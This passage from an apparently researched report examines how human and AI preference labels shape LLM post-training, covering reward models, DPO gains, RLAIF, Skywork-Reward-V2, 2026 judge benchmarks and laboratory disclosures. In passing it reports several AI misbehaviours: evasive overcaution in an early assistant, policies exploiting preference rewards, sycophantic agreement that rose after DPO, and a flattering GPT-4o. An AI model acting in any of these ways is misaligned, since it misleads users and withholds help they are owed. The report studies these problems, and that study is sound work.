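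Having more pairs helped surprisingly little. The record scores came from two reward models, one trained only on the multilingual pairs and the other only on the English ones. A reward model trained on all the pairs scored 78.5% and 68.9%, barely better than the one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. Training on only the 4,918 scientific pairs gave 78.4% and 68.9%, so the other 35,000 or so pairs added almost nothing by these two measures.

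The labelling instructions also shaped what the reward models learned. The guidelines asked labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench measures only whether the code works. The model trained only on code pairs picked the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give 50%.

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that had already gone through post-training. They chose the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO because it had performed substantially better than PPO or DPO with similar data in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. With the English reward model, Llama's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard and from 52.5 to 60.0 on WildBench, a test built from real user requests.

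These gains are large, but LLM judges score both tests, and some evidence suggests that style contributed. The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but produced the weakest policy, which scored 69.8 on Arena Hard. An older reward model from the HelpSteer2-Preference work scored nearly 12 points lower on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it reached 80.7 on Arena Hard.

Length affected the English reward model much more than the multilingual one. The English model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. So the reward model with the stronger bias toward length produced the policy that the LLM judges preferred, which would make sense if the judges share that bias. The two policies also trained on different prompts,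 in different languages, so length may not be the whole explanation.

### With and without the preference stage

Open models provide a more direct test, because their developers publish scores from before and after the preference stage. The table shows how DPO changed the scores of three Tülu 3 models and two OLMo 3 models relative to SFT. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the Tülu 3 pairs, and the OLMo 3 pairs are the ones from the two Qwen3 models.

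| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 405B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, LLM judge) | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 | +6.7 | +9.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
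| PopQA (factual recall) | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| Safety | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 | +1.9 | +0.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 has the largest gain in every column. Its score is the share of prompts on which an LLM judge picks the model's answer over a reference model's. In Tülu 3, it accounted for 43% of the total gain from DPO at 8 billion parameters, 54% at 70 billion and 89% at 405 billion. Without it, the largest model's average would have risen little in the preference stage.

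The version of AlpacaEval 2 in the table corrects for length, but an LLM judge could still reward formatting, tone or the appearance of thoroughness. Training may also have taught the models preferences similar to the judge's, because GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 pairs and AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports a result that hints at this: when GPT-4o's labels replaced the rule of always preferring the larger model's response, performance was comparable except on AlpacaEval 2.

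Exact instructions are a useful test because a program can verify whether an answer follows them, for example by counting its paragraphs. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved by 8.3 points on these instructions, and style can't explain that gain. But both OLMo 3 models got worse at following them after DPO.

Preference data produces small and irregular gains in a model's knowledge. Ivison and colleagues found that none of their 14 datasets changed the factuality score by more than a point. They concluded that preference training is better at teaching chat skills and style than new facts.

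The results for mathematics and code are harder to interpret. The OLMo 3 models had little room to improve on MATH, where both already scored above 94 after SFT. DPO helped considerably on harder tests. Scores on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they rose by 7.3 and 6.1 points.

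These gains show that training on pairs can improve reasoning, but they are poor evidence for the value of human preferences. The OLMo 3 labels recorded only which Qwen3 model had written each answer, and nobody judged which answer was better. The Tülu 3 results at least involve a judge comparing answers, but pairs aimed specifically at mathematics and code did not improve either skill, and Lambert and colleagues left them out.

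Verifiable rewards can replace some of what DPO contributes. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, SFT alone averaged 70.1 across benchmarks. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. DPO therefore added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed. Each result comes from a single run, and differences of about a point on individual benchmarks could be noise.

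Longer reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning scores while lowering its chat score. The OLMo team trained the 32-billion-parameter model for about three times as many steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1. Its score on a second test of following exact instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its mathematics improved. But its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

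Theory gives a reason to expect preference data to fall short on such tasks. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on preferences alone can leave a model significantly worse than the best achievable one, even with unlimited error-free labels on its own latest answers. This can happen because comparisons only rank answers, whereas a verifiable reward scores each one. The proof doesn't estimate how much a typical model loses.

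Preference training can also have side effects that the usual benchmarks miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs labelled by a GPT model gave a lower rate than training only on pairs made from two Qwen models.

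Recent training recipes tend to use human preferences more narrowly than InstructGPT did. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as the primary stage of NVIDIA's reinforcement learning. RLHF comes later, to improve instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. Human labels still help train the reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one trained on HelpSteer3, human votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture, and adds a bonus for good, concise answers because reward models can't be relied on to ignore length.

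In *Rufus-Air* (2026), developers tried to use RLHF more widely by taking prompts from three human preference datasets and scoring the policy's answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. HelpSteer3's prompts covered more kinds of task, but the reward model's scores were unreliable on them, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Prompts that set complex constraints or required the model to act as an agent were unsuitable for the same reason. The developers settled on the prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary conversations that Anthropic released in 2022, and added a length penalty.

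## Experiments comparing human labels with AI labels

Language models chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 pairs, and training on both datasets still improved models, so it may not matter much whether the labels come from people. On summaries and everyday conversation, AI labels have done about as well as human ones since 2023. In the most detailed comparison so far, however, human labels helped far more than AI labels, but mainly when annotators worked with written guidelines, a search engine and AI tools. Tests of newer AI judges in 2026 have had mixed results.

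### How a language model labels a pair

To get a preference label from a language model, a developer gives it a description of the task, the request and two answers numbered 1 and 2, and asks which answer is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did this at Google with PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took each label from the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, so a label such as 0.6 to 0.4 also recorded the model's confidence.

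AI judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position. Lee and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding labelled examples to the prompt didn't help with summaries, and adding eight lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The size of the judge mattered more than most of these details. Agreement on summaries was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest.

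According to Lambert, AI feedback began with pairwise labels like these, and developers later used the same kind of judge to evaluate models and score answers against rubrics.

### Written principles in place of harm labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI feedback to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful. They started with a model trained on human labels to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. The model repeated the criticism and rewriting several times, and Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the final rewrites.

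The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better satisfied a principle. Bai and colleagues mixed these AI labels about harm with human labels about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. About ten principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, replaced the human labels about harm, whereas ordinary RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. A team that changes its mind about what counts as harmful can rewrite a principle without paying for a new round of labelling.

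Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on AI harm labels to an older one trained on human harm labels. The older assistant often dodged controversial questions because its labellers had rewarded evasive answers. Extra votes can't remove a bias that labellers share, but written principles offered a way to avoid it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to human labels, though. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who judged the finished assistants to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human training labels came from an earlier project and had rewarded evasive answers. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

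### Near-parity on summaries and conversation

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more directly. They started with existing pairs with human labels, including the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harm. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. They then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each reward model and asked people to rank the answers.

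| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the table is statistically significant. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately. They rated as harmless 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the SFT model. The advantage of AI labels over human labels was statistically significant here.

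The judge agreed with 78% of the human labels on summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues had estimated that people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. On harmlessness, the judge matched only 72% of the human labels even with its best prompt, yet training on AI labels did best on this task. A judge that often disagrees with human labels can still produce good training data, perhaps because some of the human labels it disagrees with are wrong.

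Weak judges were also surprisingly useful. A model trained with labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, which agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time, still wrote summaries that people preferred to the SFT model's 68% of the time. That was three points lower than with the largest model's labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. If every disagreement with a human label were a random error, then by the formula for random flips, a label from the smallest model would be worth about a fifth of a label from the largest. The small loss fits the theoretical result that random errors do limited damage when labels are plentiful.

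Unlike a team of people, an LLM judge can also score every answer while the policy trains. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smallest model, asking it to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 and using the rating as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike a reward model, doesn't depend on labels for an earlier policy's answers. Lee and colleagues also estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They found that mixing the two was no better than using human labels alone, though they tried only some of the possible ways to mix them.

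AI labels may not come as close to human labels on specialist work as they do on Reddit summaries. A reader who has the Reddit post and two summaries of it has nearly everything needed to choose between them. Someone comparing two summaries of a supply contract may also need to know which clauses the company has regretted signing, which is in neither the documents nor the AI judge's training data. A judge that misunderstands a company's rule will probably make the same mistake on every pair that involves it, so the errors won't average out.

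The standard of comparison would be different too. Matching labellers who agree with each other about three-quarters of the time is easier than matching an experienced lawyer whose judgement other lawyers would accept. Lee and colleagues say, as a precaution, that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, but their experiments didn't test any of those fields.

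### Combining human and AI labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

The most detailed evidence for human labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes eight reward models from the company Skywork AI. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources to work out which of the existing labels to trust. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs.

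When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set, the reward model hardly improved. They also trained a reward model on each popular public dataset, using the same method, and averaged its scores on seven tests of picking the better answer. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4, scored 68.8. The mixture used for the smallest Tülu 3 model gave 68.7, and HelpSteer3, which has carefully checked human labels, gave 68.2. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset, which was not one of these three.

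These scores, like those for Ivison and colleagues' 14 datasets, don't isolate the effect of the labels, but they don't suggest that human labels are better in general. A set of 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena averaged only 61.7, although it scored highest of any dataset at predicting other Chatbot Arena votes. Anthropic's early human comparisons on harmful requests had the lowest average, 44.8. A reward model trained on human labels seems to learn the preferences of the people who supplied them, under whatever instructions those people had.

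Liu and colleagues checked the pairs in two stages. Stage 1 covered just under a million pairs, in eight rounds. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging that pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then corrected the notes and labelled some of the pairs, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could also consult leading AI models, but made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the annotators' labels the gold labels.

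In each round, they trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For every gold pair the reward model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched up to four for a correct prediction at 60% confidence and one for a correct prediction at 90% confidence. This concentrated the next round of labelling on pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence.

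A panel of language models then voted on a label for each fetched pair. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. Lee and colleagues had found that fixed examples made a language model worse at judging summaries. The examples here may have helped because they were chosen to resemble the pair being labelled.

Stage 2 checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people, using the best reward model from Stage 1 and a second one trained only on human-checked labels. When the best model's preference differed from a pair's existing label, the panel of language models set the label. A further filter kept labels that matched the second reward model and either the first reward model or the panel. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. For two older public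 reward models used together as a filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

This process left 26 million pairs, of which people had fully checked fewer than 500,000, or under 2%. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on all 26 million, averaged 85.8 on the seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an earlier version of the project, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs had already outscored that 70-billion-parameter model.

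### What the human annotators added

Liu and colleagues ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time, to see which steps mattered. They used only the first of the eight rounds because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Starting from the same small set of checked pairs, they added new pairs and varied who checked them.

Checking by people raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could easily be chance. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels added 0.9 points, about two-fifths of the difference between AI and human checking. A company could get part of the benefit of human labels by having people label a small set and reusing it as examples.

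Another ablation varied the information and tools available to annotators. The reward model initially scored 71.0. Its score rose by 0.4 points with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had the notes and guideline for each pair, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI tools. Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.4-point gain from annotators without extra help could therefore be noise, as could the 0.1-point gain from language models.

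So human judgement added little by itself, but a lot when annotators had good instructions and tools. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the tools, because Liu and colleagues didn't test AI judges with the same ones. The annotators could search the web and consult reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The early AI judges were mostly older chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some couldn't browse the web. The annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better, so part of their contribution may have been to remove ambiguous cases.

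Liu and colleagues later relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective choices | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human checking | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Unaided people beat language models by six points on objective choices, such as whether a fact is right, and by 13 on subjective ones. If that pattern holds, human labels are most valuable for subjective choices. But the table's results are biased towards the combined methods, because people using AI tools made the gold labels. Unaided people disagreed with the gold labels on 19% of objective choices, and some of those disagreements were probably mistakes that a search would have caught.

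AI labels did slightly better in a longer experiment. Over all eight rounds, the reward model reached 72.2 with unchecked pairs, 74.2 with checking by AI alone and 79.0 with human guidance. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added those pairs to the training data. This raised the score with human guidance to 83.0, but the AI-only score barely changed, reaching 74.5. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, and the AI-only filter may have rejected too many correct labels.

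These experiments all used AI judges from 2025 or earlier. Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic checking didn't give satisfactory results, but also that they couldn't afford to run the latest reasoning models at scale. One of their results suggests that better judges could change the outcome. They combined the votes of every language model used in the project, including later ones with web search, and this panel averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, about the same as their 8-billion-parameter reward model. The panel was better on a test of correct answers, at 89.6 against 83.4, and slightly worse at predicting human votes, at 75.7 against 77.3. They didn't train a reward model on labels from this stronger panel alone, though that would have been the most informative comparison.

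Their experience with the annotators also complicates the case for human labels. On mathematics and code, they found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators, who couldn't be experts in every field. For some specialist questions, they considered AI with tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

### AI judges in 2026

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested newer models on a subject where even experts find it hard to agree. In their benchmark, models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

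Baig and colleagues found that researchers' initial preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Counting only strongly confident judgements made after discussion raised agreement to 68%. Requiring the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it further. Their final set has 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with its labels 77% of the time.

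The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the experts' labels with maximum reasoning and 48% with little reasoning. The other leading models agreed with about 41% or more, but none was clearly better than chance. These included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee agreement with experts on this task.

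With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance, but part of it arose because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its research question, which Baig and colleagues had told both researchers and models not to do. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A consistent error like this is damaging in a large set of training labels, but a developer who notices it can sometimes fix it by rewriting the prompt.

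The conditions were also unequal, because the researchers discussed their disagreements and the models had no discussion stage. A reader of the *TASTE* summary on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models had used little text to reason and no web search. The reader thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough to reach a considered opinion.

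TASTE also can't detect a model whose judgement is better than the researchers', because it counts every disagreement as an error. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this by measuring results. A model receives a fixed research problem, designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The benchmark has eight such tasks, and at least two human experts attempted each one. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

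Designing experiments and learning from their outcomes is a different skill from comparing two proposals on paper, so the TasteVal results don't offset the poor scores on TASTE. They do weaken any argument that a model with low agreement must lack research judgement. Which measure suits a company depends on what the model is for. A model that has to follow the preferences of the company's lawyers needs labels that agree with those lawyers, while a model that has to find faster algorithms can learn from how fast the algorithms run.

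Machine labels have also beaten human ones, but which labels are better can depend on the training method, even for the same conversations. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and uses it to label preference pairs. On Anthropic's public conversation data, people compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on 50,000 of the original human labels. They preferred the model trained on the probe's labels when both models were trained with IPO, a close relative of DPO. They preferred the other model when both were trained with DPO, which was more sensitive to errors in the labels. Each result comes from 250 comparisons by four annotators.

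In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same legal experts evaluated the same answers both by choosing between pairs and by scoring against a rubric. Their time would have cost clients roughly $242,000, according to Snorkel AI's write-up of the study. Pairwise choices ranked the answers far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (where 1 is a perfect ranking) against 0.150 for rubrics, and took less than half the time. The same pattern held for LLM judges.

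Individual choices between legal answers were right only 67% of the time, against 54% for rubrics. The much better overall ranking suggests that many of the errors were random and cancelled out when the choices were combined. The results suggest that a company using either an LLM judge or a lawyer should be cautious about replacing simple comparisons with a rubric, at least for legal work. They don't establish that an LLM judge can replace a lawyer.

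The accuracy of LLM judges is becoming harder to measure because AI labels are now common in the tests too. Liu and colleagues note that language models or automatic procedures produced most of the labels in their benchmarks. They therefore ran a separate check against human judgements, in which the best reward model in their standard series agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge long research reports, uses labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini produced and people then verified. The benchmark excludes those two models from the judges it tests, so neither is scored against its own labels. Other language models may still have similar preferences, so the human check still matters.

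One practical way to find doubtful AI labels is to check whether several AI judges agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports a test of this on grammar corrections. When three AI judges were unanimous, their label matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases, compared with 57.9% when they split two to one. These numbers are small, since the unanimous group had 50 pairs and 77.4% can therefore only mean 24 out of 31.

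A company could accept the labels on which all the AI judges agree and send the rest to its experts. RLTHF uses a similar idea, asking people to correct only the labels an AI is likely to have got wrong. But in the grammar test, people also agreed with each other less often on the pairs the AI judges disagreed on, so some of the experts' time would go to pairs with no clear answer.

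## What leading laboratories report and buy

Between 2022 and 2024, Anthropic and Meta published fairly detailed accounts of the human comparisons used to train their models. Later reports from the leading laboratories discuss verifiable rewards, AI feedback and rubrics more, and rarely give the number of human labels. Meanwhile, spending on human work has grown to billions of dollars a year. Much of that money now goes to experts who write tasks and marking criteria, and no laboratory publishes how much it still spends on having people choose between two answers.

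### When laboratories published the numbers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's first large collection of preference data, the source of the HH-RLHF conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

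The workers made about 86,000 comparisons of an early model's answers, then about 54,000 of answers that a reward model had selected as the best of several. They made the last 22,000 over about five weeks, while Anthropic retrained its models roughly once a week so that the workers were always judging answers from a recent model. RLHF raised the larger models' scores on standard language tests only when the questions came without worked examples, and it lowered the small models' scores. Preference training seems to have made the large models' existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones.

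Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons, nearly nine times Anthropic's total. Meta collected them in weekly batches, 14 by Lambert's count, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. The new batches kept the reward model accurate as the chat model's answers changed. Meta stopped collecting hand-written answers for SFT after 27,540, partly because the model's answers had become about as good as the annotators'.

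The Llama 2 paper also contains one of the strongest statements of the first claim by any laboratory. It suggests that the writing abilities of language models are "fundamentally driven by RLHF", because judging an answer is easier than writing one. The team didn't train a version without the comparisons to test this hypothesis.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training at Meta. Annotators compared answers from two different models and could then edit the preferred one to improve it, which gave three ranked answers instead of two. For DPO, Meta trained mainly on the newest batches to keep the data on-policy. Models generated most of the SFT answers. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English conversation and about 7% code, but the paper doesn't give the total number of comparisons.

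In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI no longer disclosed its training method or the make-up of its dataset, but it did compare GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a set of exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so GPT-4 evidently got almost all its exam knowledge from pretraining. Multiple-choice questions don't measure how clearly a model explains itself or how well it follows instructions.

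### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in January 2025, is the most serious challenge to the first claim. It describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason without preference pairs, a reward model or SFT. To train it, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests.

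For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and a second rule rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each solution with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

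In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. DeepSeek avoided using a trained reward model for these problems to prevent the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

R1-Zero shows that a model can improve enormously without preference data, at least in subjects with checkable answers, which rules out the broadest version of the first claim. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar result. Training on only 3,995 problems with automatic checks raised the largest Qwen3 model's score on the same competition from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Meta's annotators made about 355 times that many comparisons for Llama 2, though a checker can score any number of new answers to a problem, while a comparison covers only two.

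R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make the second model, R1, DeepSeek added several rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning, and used a reward model trained on preferences only in the final stage. Another DeepSeek model, V3, labeled the 66,000 pairs used to train that reward model, judging each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because in longer runs the policy began to exploit them.

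The last stage of R1's training raised its AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8. Its scores on two chat tests rose more, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena Hard. These gains can't all be attributed to the preference rewards, because the stage also included checkable problems, and LLM judges score both chat tests. Still, the Tülu 3 models also gained most from DPO in chat. The preferences used for R1 also came from a model.

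People had some part in shaping R1's style. DeepSeek asked annotators to rewrite some of the model's reasoning in a more natural, conversational way, had a language model imitate their rewrites, and had people check the results. The rewrites conveyed the annotators' preferences without anyone having to label pairs.

### What later reports disclose and withhold

Most of the reports since R1 describe a mixture of rewards, in which human preferences cover the tasks that nothing else can score. Qwen3's final stage of reinforcement learning, for example, covered more than 20 kinds of task. It used rules to check what they could, such as whether an answer had the required format. Where a reference answer existed, a language model compared the new answer with it. For everything else, Alibaba trained a reward model on human preference data. The report doesn't give the number of comparisons.

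Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, went further in replacing people. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model compares pairs of its own answers against written rubrics, and the results become its reward. Some rubrics describe good answers in general, while others forbid particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question. Moonshot first trained the model as a judge on preference datasets, then kept improving its judgement with results from tasks that a program could check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also uses rules to score reasoning tasks and a judging model, with a separate rubric for each prompt, to score general tasks.

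The American laboratories give less detail. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the company put more computing power into reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards and rewards from judging models, and its model card lists human preference data among the training material. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 describes light SFT, then reinforcement learning on hard prompts, then a light round of DPO to deal with remaining faults in answer quality. The announcement doesn't say who or what labelled the DPO pairs.

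Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback and constitutional AI among the models' training methods, and data-labelling services and paid contractors among their data sources. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions only information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". A few months earlier, OpenAI had said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users contributed to an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

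All of these laboratories have used both human and machine judgements, but Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A laboratory's system card might read much the same whether it spent heavily on human comparisons for its newest model or hardly used them. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest.

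Laboratories' reports may also understate their use of human preference data. A company reveals little by saying that it used unit tests, because everyone does, but it may want to keep its expert comparisons and the instructions behind them secret. The absence of human labels from a report is therefore weak evidence that they no longer matter.

### The human work behind an automatic check

The verifiable rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero arguably still depend on human knowledge, since people had to write the problems and tests. On this view, the laboratories have moved people from judging answers to building the systems used to grade them.

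In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, mathematicians describe writing problems for AI training. The platform advertises $50 an hour, but half the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's problems, which pay $25. If the model solves a problem quickly, the problem counts as too easy and the writer earns nothing for the time spent on it. This rule follows from the arithmetic of GRPO, in which a problem the model always solves teaches it nothing. As models improve, problems at the right level of difficulty get harder to write, and people who can write them get harder to find.

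Human-written checks can also be wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that software developers had already screened, after examining 138 of its problems that models often failed. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of companies that sell training data by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that 59.4% of those problems had substantial faults. If a test rejects correct code, training on it penalises the model for correct answers, and more attempts at the same problem won't fix this.

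*Feeding the machine*, a report The Verge published in December 2025, points out that code either runs or doesn't, but no equivalent test decides whether a legal brief is good. Most professional work lacks such a test, so AI companies pay lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics. In one of OpenAI's medical examples, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns credit if it advises checking for a pulse, finding a defibrillator and performing CPR, and there are 16 more criteria. A judging model marks each criterion as met or not, and the points add up to a score that reinforcement learning can use.

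People who write rubrics told The Verge that a single one can easily take ten hours or more. According to people in the data industry, laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, which together contain millions of criteria.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of this kind of work, follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost a marketing career to AI. Katya joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. They invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the laboratory only as "the client" and cancelled the project within days. Katya's next assignment, judging real conversations with a chatbot for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, was closer to traditional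 preference work.

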